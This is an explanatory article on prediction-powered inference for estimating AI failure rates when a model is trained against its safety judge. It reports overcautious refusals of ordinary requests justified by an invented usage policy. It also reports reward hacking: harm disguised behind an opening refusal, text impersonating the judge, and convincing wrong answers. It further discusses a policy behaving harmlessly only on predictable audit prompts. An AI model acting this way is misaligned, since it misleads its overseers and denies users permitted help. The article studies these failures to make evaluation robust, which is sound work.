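# Prediction-powered safety estimates when the evaluated model is optimized against its judge

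## What is a prediction-powered safety estimate?

A prediction-powered safety estimate is a statistical estimate of how often an AI model produces harmful output. An automated *judge*, usually a language model or a smaller classifier, marks a large number of the model's outputs as harmful or acceptable. Human reviewers label a small random subset of those outputs. The gap between their labels and the judge's verdicts on that subset is used to correct the judge's average. The aim is to gain precision from the large, cheap set of verdicts without carrying over the judge's mistakes.

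The statistical method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements, with applications from proteomics to census analysis. *AutoEval Done Right*, an ICML paper, applied it to evaluating AI models, including language models. Safety work adds a complication that protein data does not have, because the developer may have trained the model to satisfy the same judge whose verdicts serve as the predictions. A red team (testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour) may also have used the judge to pick which outputs to report. In either case, the outputs are skewed toward those the judge gets wrong.

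### The failure rate

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model that produces the outputs, and people now use the word for any model being trained or evaluated. The evaluator wants to know the policy's *failure rate*, the share of its outputs that are harmful. A failure rate means little unless it is reported with the policy, its settings and the prompts it answered. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the model's responses to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of a conversation), 94.67% of the responses were harmless, a failure rate of about 5.3%. With the system prompt of the consumer site claude.ai, the same model had a failure rate of about 0.5%.

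The choice of prompts matters as much. OpenAI built the main test set for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. It also advises against comparing scores from different system cards because it revises its graders and datasets over time.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic graded its test conservatively, counting many responses that discouraged drug use against the model because they contained procedural detail. In a prediction-powered estimate, a human reviewer reads an output and applies a stated rubric, and the resulting verdict, the *human label*, is treated as the truth. Reviewers make mistakes, but the method has no higher standard to check them against.

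### The judge alone, or reviewers alone

In an invented example, a policy has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are harmful. Its judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the harmless ones. These figures give the following counts.

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

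The 50 harmful outputs that the judge accepts are *missed failures*. The 190 harmless outputs that it flags are *false alarms*. An evaluator who simply averages the judge's verdicts reports a failure rate of 6.4%, since

$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.045 + 0.019 = 0.064.$$

The excess of 1.4 percentage points, or 140 outputs in 10,000, is the number of false alarms minus the number of missed failures. A judge's average is right only if the two kinds of error cancel out, and nothing ensures that they do. When harm is rare they tend not to, because even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most outputs are harmless.

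Running the judge on more outputs narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the judge's bias. With 10,000 verdicts, the standard error of the judge's average (the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average) is about 0.24 points. A conventional 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 5.9% to 6.9%, which excludes the true value of 5%.

Human labels have the opposite problem. If reviewers label a random 400 of the outputs, the share that they find harmful is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but a noisy one. Its standard error is

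$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0475}{400}} \approx 0.0109,$$

or 1.09 points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side then stretches about 2.1 points each way, which for a failure rate of 5% is the difference between 3% and 7%. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, halving it takes four times as many. Narrowing the interval to half a point each way would take about 7,300 labels, most of the 10,000.

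The cost of human labels depends on who can do the labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares hate-speech labels for short social-media comments from crowd workers, at about 8.3 cents each, with labels from a language model, at about a tenth of a cent. At those prices, 10,000 verdicts cost about $830 from people and $10 from the model. Expert labels can cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours. Red-teaming can also be expensive because it produces so many outputs to label. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, makes up to 10,000 attempts per harmful request. The researchers gathered 6,642 human labels, and they sent reviewers only outputs that a judge had already flagged, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.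 That is sensible for studying false alarms, but it doesn't show which harmful outputs the judge missed.

### The PPI estimator

PPI uses the judge for volume and the reviewers for correction. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge flags output $i$ and 0 if it accepts it. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if a reviewer labels the output harmful and 0 otherwise. The judge scores $N$ outputs, and reviewers label a random $n$ of them, which make up the *audit*. The estimate of the failure rate is

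$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \; + \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{audit}} (Y_j - f_j).$$

The sum over all $N$ outputs is the judge's average, 6.4% in the example. The sum over the audit is the *correction term*, which the PPI literature calls the rectifier. Each audited output adds $+1$ to this sum if the judge missed a failure, $-1$ if the judge raised a false alarm, and nothing if judge and reviewer agree. In the invented population, missed failures make up 0.5% of outputs and false alarms 1.9%, so the correction term averages $-1.4$ points over repeated audits. The estimate therefore averages 5%, the true failure rate.

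Any one audit will give an estimate near that. Suppose the reviewers find 22 harmful outputs among the 400, and the judge flagged 20 of those plus 7 harmless ones. The reviewers' average is 5.5%. The correction term is $(2 - 7)/400$, or $-1.25$ points, so PPI gives $6.4 - 1.25 = 5.15\%$. This is below 5.5% because the judge flagged 27 of the audited outputs, or 6.75%, but only 6.4% of all 10,000. By chance, the audit included slightly too many flagged outputs, and PPI uses the judge's verdicts on the full set to adjust for that.

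*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for the method. The audited outputs must come from the same population as the others, the judge must not have learned from the audit's labels, and the judge's inputs must be available for every output. The judge does not have to be accurate, because a random audit measures its average error without bias whether that error is large or small. A poor judge makes the safety estimate less precise but does not bias it.

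The precision follows from the variance, which has one part for each sum:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

$\operatorname{Var}(Y - f)$ measures how much the judge's error varies from output to output. It is divided by the small number $n$, so it usually dominates. $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ measures how much the verdicts themselves vary, and the large $N$ makes its contribution minor. In the example, $Y - f$ differs from zero on 2.4% of outputs and averages $-0.014$, so

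$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - f) = 0.024 - 0.014^2 \approx 0.0238, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(f) = 0.064 \times 0.936 \approx 0.0599.$$

The variance of the estimate is then $0.0238/400 + 0.0599/10{,}000 \approx 0.0000655$, so the standard error is 0.81 points, compared with 1.09 for the same 400 labels without the judge.

Strictly, this formula applies to two independent samples, both representing what the policy would do on a wider population of similar prompts. If the audited 400 outputs come from the 10,000, averaging the judge's scores over the remaining 9,600 meets this requirement and leaves the standard error at 0.81. If the evaluator cares only about these 10,000 outputs, the judge's average over them has no sampling error, and the standard error falls to about 0.76.

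### How far to rely on the judge

Plain PPI can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Song and colleagues show that, when the audit covers a small share of the outputs, this happens once $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ exceeds twice the covariance between verdict and label. A small increase in false alarms can be enough. If the judge in the example flagged 5% of harmless outputs instead of 2%, still catching 90% of harmful ones, plain PPI would have a standard error of 1.16 points, compared with 1.09 from human labels alone. The false alarms would add more variance to the correction term than the judge's agreement with the human labels would remove.

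The remedy is to let the judge count for less. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a *tuning weight* $\lambda$ that sets how strongly the estimate depends on the judge:

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{audit}} Y_j \; + \; \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{audit}} f_j\right).$$

The estimate now starts from the reviewers' average. The bracket compares how often the judge flags outputs in general with how often it flags the audited ones, and so indicates whether the audit happened to draw an unusually suspicious or unusually innocent batch. With $\lambda = 1$ the formula is plain PPI in a different order. With $\lambda = 0$ the judge drops out. The bracket averages zero over random audits, so any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased, and the evaluator is free to choose the value that minimizes the variance

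$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - \lambda f)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2 \operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

For a failure rate, the best choice is

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

In the example judge and reviewer both mark 4.5% of outputs as harmful, so the covariance is $0.045 - 0.05 \times 0.064 = 0.0418$, and $\lambda^{*} = 0.0418/(1.04 \times 0.0599) \approx 0.67$. There is a plain reading of that number. Of the 640 outputs that the judge flags, 450 are harmful, about 70%, while among those that it accepts hardly any are. One surplus flagged output in the audit therefore signals about 0.7 of a surplus harmful one. Plain PPI subtracts a whole one, which is too much. (The factor 1.04 lowers the weight from 0.70 to 0.67 because the judge's average over 10,000 outputs has a little sampling error of its own.)

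Putting $\lambda = 0.67$ into the variance formula gives

$$\frac{0.01838}{400} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.0599}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0000486,$$

and a standard error of 0.70 points. In the audit described above, with 22 harmful outputs, the tuned estimate is $5.5 + 0.67 \times (6.40 - 6.75) \approx 5.27\%$. Reviewers working without the judge would need about 980 labels to match the precision that tuned PPI gets from 400, a saving whose size depends on the correlation between verdicts and labels. The table sets the three estimates side by side, for the judge of the example and for the one that raises more false alarms. All figures are illustrative.

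| Standard error with 400 human labels | Judge flags 2% of harmless outputs | Judge flags 5% of harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.09 points | 1.09 points |
| Plain PPI | 0.81 points | 1.16 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.70 points | 0.85 points |

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the covariance in advance and estimates $\lambda$ from the audit itself. As a result, the guarantee that tuned PPI is never worse than human labels alone holds only for large audits, and may not hold when the audit contains only a handful of failures. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), who apply the method to comparisons of machine-translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, conclude that the automatic score doesn't have to agree with human judgments, only vary consistently with them. Even a metric that tends to run opposite to human judgment can save labels, because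 the tuning gives it a negative weight.

Survey statisticians have long used easily obtained information about a whole population to sharpen an estimate from a few interviews. They call plain PPI for an average the difference estimator, and the tuned version corresponds to their generalized regression estimator. In computer simulation, the bracket in the tuned formula would be called a control variate, which is a quantity with a known average of zero, added to a noisy estimate because its fluctuations offset some of the noise. PPI's main contributions are extending the idea beyond averages and treating the predictor as a black box, which suits a judge whose workings nobody fully understands.

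### Pressure in two directions

The judge in the example has fixed error rates, which assumes that the policy was not optimized against it. A policy is *optimized against its judge* when the judge's verdicts have influenced which outputs exist or which ones reach the evaluator. Training and red-teaming both do this, but they tend to cause opposite errors.

Training rewards outputs that the judge accepts. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the policy is updated to make responses that scored above the group's average more likely. A harmful response that the judge wrongly accepts gets the same reward as a good one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), whose survey *Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies of such errors, point out that the procedure amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes. Random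 errors mostly slow learning down. The dangerous errors depend on some feature of the response that the policy can learn to reproduce. If the 50 missed failures in the invented example share such a feature, training rewards the policy for producing more of them.

Training a model against its judge can push the judge's average far from the truth, as an experiment on arithmetic shows. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a language model answer grade-school word problems and judge its own answers without access to the correct ones, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy, measured with a hidden answer key, stayed near 0.20. The size of this gap is not typical, because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning, which left many wrong answers that training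 could make more convincing. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems are also less serious than harmful replies, but the same drift can occur with any judge that accepts some bad outputs.

Red-teaming searches for outputs that the judge flags. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of targeted requests, that count as having produced harmful output. In a best-of-N attack, a program makes small random changes to a harmful request, collects many responses and keeps the one that the judge rates most harmful. Another attack uses the judge's verdicts directly to search for a better prompt. Neither is meant to deceive the judge, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes, but both collect false alarms. A judge that flags 2% of harmless responses is rarely wrong about any one of them, but if its errors are independent, it has a slightly better than even chance of flagging at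 least one in 35. A search that stops at the first flag would then record a successful attack even though the policy gave only harmless responses.

The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in work on training and work on red-teaming. In work on training, a positive verdict means that the checker accepted the answer, so a false positive is a missed failure. In work on red-teaming, a positive verdict means that the judge found harm, so a false positive is a false alarm. A judge's average understates the failure rate when missed failures outnumber false alarms and overstates it when the reverse is true. The same judge can therefore make a policy look too safe after training and too dangerous under attack.

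## What happens to a judge's errors when a model is trained against it?

Training a policy against a judge can change the share of harmful outputs the judge catches, even though the judge still gives the same verdict on the same output. That share is an average over the harmful outputs the policy writes, and training changes which ones it writes. A catch rate of 90% measured before training can therefore be badly wrong afterwards, even if it was measured carefully.

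### How training multiplies missed failures

Suppose the harmful outputs in the invented example come in two kinds. The judge flags all the blatant ones but accepts all the disguised ones, which open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Before training, the policy produces 450 blatant outputs and 50 disguised ones in every 10,000, so the judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs.

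During training, the policy writes eight responses to one prompt, of which five are blatantly harmful, two are disguised harm and one is an honest refusal. The judge gives the blatant ones a 0 and the other three a 1, so blatant harm becomes rarer on this prompt, while refusals and disguised harm both become more common. In the next round, the policy writes disguised responses more often, so they receive more reward in total. After enough rounds, most of the remaining harm may be disguised, and the judge will catch little of it.

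Whether a flaw spreads depends on how often the judge rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define a flaw's *exposure* as the rate at which the starting policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. If 2% of responses show the flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, a training step with 256 responses rewards it about three times. To test this, they planted 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone opening brace, in a small model's fine-tuning data. They then trained the model on maths problems with a judge as the only source of reward. The policy came to exploit a flaw in 12 of their 36 main runs, and the first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs.

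A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one run. Accuracy is averaged over every kind of answer, but a policy can learn to exploit a judge if there is just one kind that the judge gets wrong and the policy can already produce.

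Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, and the arithmetic of the update explains why. It measures each reward against the group's average, in units of the group's spread. With yes-or-no rewards and eight responses, of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted response gets a score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, that response scores about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each accepted response scores about 0.35. Training therefore reinforces a missed failure most strongly on prompts where the judge rejects almost every other response. In safety training, these would be prompts where the judge flags almost everything the policy writes.

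Planting the flaws made the experiment possible, but it also limits what the experiment can show about ordinary training. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 flaws, and the control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A policy may never learn to exploit a judge's error if its responses almost never trigger that error.

Error rates measured before training describe how the judge performs on the model's old mix of outputs. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for automated checkers come from a fixed set of outputs. Changing the model that writes the outputs is enough to change these rates. The share of wrong answers that one checker in their survey rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger.

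### How far the judge's average can fall below the truth

Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $m$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge accepts, and $a$ the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The judge's average is $R = \theta(1-m) + (1-\theta)a$. Subtracting it from the truth gives

$$\theta - R = \theta m - (1-\theta)a.$$

The first product is the number of missed failures as a share of all outputs, and the second is the same for false alarms. Zhou derives the equivalent identity for right and wrong answers. Training against the judge tends to push $m$ up, but $m$ cannot exceed 1, and false alarms can only shrink the gap. It follows that

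$$\theta - R \leq \theta.$$

The judge can understate the failure rate by at most the failure rate itself, because it cannot report a rate below zero. This bound helps in interpreting the experiments. If a policy is wrong 80% of the time, the judge can understate its failure rate by up to 80 points. The error is at most 5 points when 5% of outputs are harmful, but an error that large would hide the entire rate the evaluator wanted to measure. The evaluator also cannot calculate the bound in advance, because it depends on the unknown $\theta$.

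In the invented example, suppose that training has left the true failure rate at 5% and the false-alarm rate at 2% of harmless outputs. The policy has swapped most of its blatant harm for the disguised kind, and the judge now catches only 20% of harmful outputs. Its average becomes

$$0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.010 + 0.019 = 0.029.$$

| Invented example, per 10,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
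|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful outputs that the judge flags | 450 | 100 |
| Missed failures | 50 | 400 |
| False alarms | 190 | 190 |
| Judge's average | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| True failure rate | 5% | 5% |

The policy is exactly as harmful after training as before, but an evaluator who watched only the judge's average would see the failure rate more than halve. The judge has gone from overstating harm by 1.4 points to understating it by 2.1. At some point in between, it missed 190 failures and raised as many false alarms, so its average was exactly right by coincidence. The outputs it accepts are also more likely to be harmful, at about one in 24 after training compared with about one in 187 before.

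Keeping the false alarms fixed is a simplification. Training penalizes any output the judge flags, whether harmless or blatantly harmful, so false alarms would probably become rarer too. If they disappeared, the judge's estimate would be 1%, and the gap would widen to 4 points.

### Experiments with an answer key

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can count the wrong answers a judge accepts at every stage of training. In Zhou's self-judging experiment, the pass rate climbed to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, and Zhou built each training pair from one answer the model had accepted and one it had rejected. The hidden answer key covered 1,319 separate questions, and the results are averages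 over three repetitions.

The decomposition shows that most of the gap existed before training, because the judge was lenient and the policy was usually wrong. The judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers, and about 79% of answers were wrong, so it overstated accuracy by 51 points. Training raised its acceptance of wrong answers to about 91% and added 23 points to the gap, bringing it to 74, close to the ceiling of 79.

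Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, Zhou gave those for a subset of 128 questions to the original, untrained judge, which could not have become more lenient during training. Its acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 65% to 89%. The answers also fooled judges from other model families. A control run suggests that rewarding the judge's verdicts was the cause. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one point.

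The drift does not always occur. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma, a model from another family. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no gain in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. The gap also shrinks when the policy makes fewer mistakes, as the bound implies. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason before answering, about 84% of its answers were right, and the gap was 8.6 points out of a possible 16.4. A policy that is harmful 5% of the time is closer to this case than to the main result. Its judge could still miss half the failures, but the error in percentage points would be small.

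In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same kind of word problem. The judges were separate models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and fixed weights. The study covered 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs each. For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially passed 80% of correct answers, then tracked the share of wrong answers it passed. That share rose in all 12 pairings, from 16–56% before training to 47–99% late in training.

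The table shows results for the seven judges that Wang paired with the smaller policy. Judge quality is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so a judge that guesses would get 0.5. The policy's accuracy started at 0.33.

| Judge | Judge quality before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.33 |
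| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.25 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.21 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.09 |

Even the best of these judges ended up accepting about three times as many wrong answers as before. The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

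To compare judges that started from different levels, Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in accepted wrong answers divided by the largest rise possible. For the best judge in the table, which went from 16% to 47%, this comes to about 0.37. Policies tended to exploit better judges less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between depth and judge quality across the 12 pairings. The 95% interval, −0.94 to −0.14, is probably too narrow because several pairings share a judge or a policy. Within each model family, the policy exploited the larger judge less. Across families, size did not fully explain depth, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

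Other parts of the study were inconclusive. Wang tested whether the speed of exploitation depends on the judge itself or on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. In two comparisons planned in advance, the pairing with the larger difference in ability was exploited sooner, which is evidence against the second explanation. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Wang also tried to predict the depth of exploitation for three new judges from measurements taken before training. The predictor selected for the test did no better than judge quality alone, and with three judges even a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of being perfect. For now, an evaluator cannot use a judge's score on a fixed test to predict how far training will degrade it.

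In a control run that rewarded true correctness, the larger policy gained 5.4 points in accuracy, so its lack of progress under the judges reflects the judges' errors. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even in the control run. Its failure to improve under a judge could therefore be a limit of the model or of the short training run, though that would not explain why its accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges.

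The pattern also appears in a more capable model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Accuracy climbed to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had started inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic. This text appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Accuracy declined sooner with a weaker judge, and adding a second copy of the policy to criticize each answer slowed the decline.

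### Does this carry over to judgments of harm?

Most of these experiments used small models, and all of them used tasks with checkable answers. Applying their results to harm judgments is an inference, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse outcomes. A policy given a maths problem beyond its ability can score only by producing a convincing wrong answer. A policy given a harmful request can almost always refuse and get full reward, which should make honest behaviour easier to learn. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound content from merely plausible content when there is no objective answer to test it against.

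Policies seem able to exploit a judge's errors on open-ended tasks too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general user instructions, with a much larger language model as the standard of quality. Policies trained against judges that scored responses directly got higher and higher scores from those judges, but eventually got lower scores from the standard. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring did well with both. However, when the researchers read the most successful policy's outputs, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them and adding a note that praised the refusal. The larger model also scored these refusals highly, so the scores alone would have made the training look successful. How closely a judge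 agreed with the standard on a fixed test set did not predict how well it worked as a reward.

An evaluation usually uses prompts the policy did not see in training, so it also matters whether exploiting the judge's errors carries over to new prompts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorized it for that one question. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points.

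Errors tied to a *kind* of question, by contrast, carried over to new questions. In training, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. The model then refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, although it had known them all. That error is closer to a false alarm than to a missed failure, but the form of an answer also carried over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. By analogy, a harmful response that the judge misses on a single training prompt may have little effect on a later evaluation, while a disguise that works on any prompt could affect all of it.

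Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on harm itself in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against safety judges, mainly Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Two other language models, which played no part in the reward, determined which responses counted as harmful. The researchers counted only the harmful responses that the training judge passed with high confidence, so their figures leave out those it passed less confidently. The table compares the start of training with its second half in three runs of the same model. All figures are for responses to harmful prompts.

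| Reward | Harmful responses | Share of harmful responses confidently missed | Confidently missed failures, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Probability from WildGuard, an open classifier | about 9.8% → 3.0% | 10% → 66% | 0.95% → 2.01% |

Training made the model safer when the reward was Jev's probability. Missed failures became rarer, but caught failures fell by a larger proportion, so the judge caught a smaller share of the failures that remained. Missed harm fell in all 11 runs with this kind of reward. When the reward was the same judge's yes-or-no verdict, total harm barely changed and missed failures rose by more than half, much as in the invented example. Missed failures also rose significantly in the other run with this reward. Lee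 and colleagues observe that with yes-or-no rewards, all eight responses scored the same in 92% of the response groups, so the model could learn nothing from those groups, and the training signal from the rest was too large.

The WildGuard run lies in between. Total harm fell by about two thirds, but missed failures doubled. Most of the extra missed failures opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. The table's figures come from the reference model that showed this rise. With the other reference model, missed failures stayed roughly flat.

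The levels in the table are less reliable than the direction in which they change. Two people labelled 200 responses from the end of two further runs with Jev's probability and judged only 13% of the suspected misses to be harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference models overstated confidently missed harm by a factor of seven to nine. The labels come only from the end of training, so they cannot confirm whether missed harm rose or fell.

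We could not tell from the judge's average which of these outcomes had occurred. Suppose the policy in the invented example had replaced 350 of its blatant outputs with harmless ones rather than disguised ones. It would then write 150 harmful outputs in 10,000, and the judge would flag 100 of them. With false alarms still at 2% of harmless outputs, the failure rate estimated by the judge would be 3.0%, compared with 2.9% when the policy disguised its harm. The true failure rate would be 1.5% rather than 5%, and the entire difference comes from harmful outputs that the judge accepted.

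## Why does a fresh random audit stay unbiased when an old calibration does not?

A random audit of the trained policy's outputs would distinguish the two cases that look alike in the judge's average. If the policy has disguised its harm, 400 randomly chosen outputs would include about 16 failures that the judge missed. If it has replaced most of its harm with harmless responses, they would include about two. Human labels from before training can't distinguish these cases because they cover outputs that the policy no longer produces.

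### Why the judge's errors cancel

Suppose the evaluator has stored all $N$ outputs. Each has a verdict $f_i$ and a label $Y_i$ that a reviewer would give it, and neither depends on which outputs the reviewers go on to read. A random audit of $n$ outputs includes each one with probability $n/N$. An output adds $(Y_i - f_i)/n$ to the correction term if the audit includes it, and nothing otherwise. Over all possible audits, the correction term therefore averages

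$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{Y_i - f_i}{n} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i.$$

PPI adds the judge's average to this, which cancels the last sum and leaves the failure rate, the share of outputs that reviewers would label harmful. The argument holds for any $f_i$, so it applies to any judge, including one that the policy has learned to exploit.

In the invented example, training shifts the correction term's average from $-1.4$ points to $+2.1$, because the judge now understates harm by 2.1 points. PPI still averages $2.9 + 2.1 = 5\%$, and the evaluator doesn't need to know that the judge has become worse. Even a judge that got every verdict wrong would not bias the estimate. It would flag 95% of the outputs, the correction term would average $-90$ points, and the estimate would still average 5%. But the estimate would be imprecise, with a standard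 error of about 2.2 points from 400 labels, twice that of the human labels alone.

*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) proves the identity for a broader class of estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also holds when the outputs are a random sample of what a model would write, and that it holds exactly, no matter how small the audit is.

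We can still safely use an old calibration to choose $\lambda$, because tuned PPI is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. A stale value only makes the estimate less precise than it could be. Estimating $\lambda$ from the current audit instead introduces a small bias that shrinks as the audit grows.

### What the proof requires of the audit

All the protection against bias comes from the random draw, so the outputs must be fixed before it happens. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) treats every value in the population as a constant, with chance entering only through the selection. In practice, the evaluator stores all 10,000 outputs and then draws the 400 at random. If the developer retrains the policy or filters the outputs after seeing the labels, those labels no longer come from a random sample of the outputs being evaluated.

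The policy must also be unable to predict which outputs will be audited. Suppose the evaluator always audits every 25th prompt, and the trained policy has learned to write harmless responses there in place of its disguised harmful ones. Reviewers would then find only blatant harm, in about 1% of the audited outputs, along with the judge's usual false alarms. The correction term would average about $-2$ points, and PPI would report a failure rate of roughly 0.9%. Choosing the audit sample at random after the outputs are stored removes this risk. It does not help if the policy behaves differently under test than in ordinary use, because the audit then estimates the failure rate only under test.

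Every output needs some chance of being selected for the audit. The chances may differ between outputs as long as the evaluator knows them and weights the labels accordingly. Reviewers who read only what the judge flags never see the failures it misses. In the example after training, they could read all 290 flagged outputs, find that 100 are harmful and estimate a failure rate of 1%, but they would miss the 400 disguised outputs. Excluding outputs because they are long or in a language that no reviewer reads also gives those outputs no chance of selection.

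Finally, the audited and unaudited outputs must come from the same model answering the same mix of prompts, and the same judge must score both. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, notes that providers often update their language models without notice. If one version of a judge scores the labelled outputs and a later version scores the rest, the errors in the first group are a poor guide to the errors in the second. Converting old scores into new ones does not reliably fix this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) fitted such conversions on 40 items and tested them on others that both versions had scored. The conversions modestly improved predictions for one judge and worsened them for another.

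### Reusing the judge's error rates

Since human labels are expensive, an evaluator may hope to measure the judge once and reuse the result. A standard method comes from disease screening, where Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to work back from the share of people who test positive to the share who are ill. For a safety judge, the starting point is the earlier formula for the judge's average, $R = \theta(1-m) + (1-\theta)a$, where $m$ is the share of harmful outputs that it accepts and $a$ the share of harmless ones that it flags. Solving for the failure rate gives

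$$\theta = \frac{R - a}{1 - m - a}.$$

With the original error rates of 10% and 2%, the judge's average of 6.4% becomes $(0.064 - 0.02)/0.88 = 5\%$, as it should.

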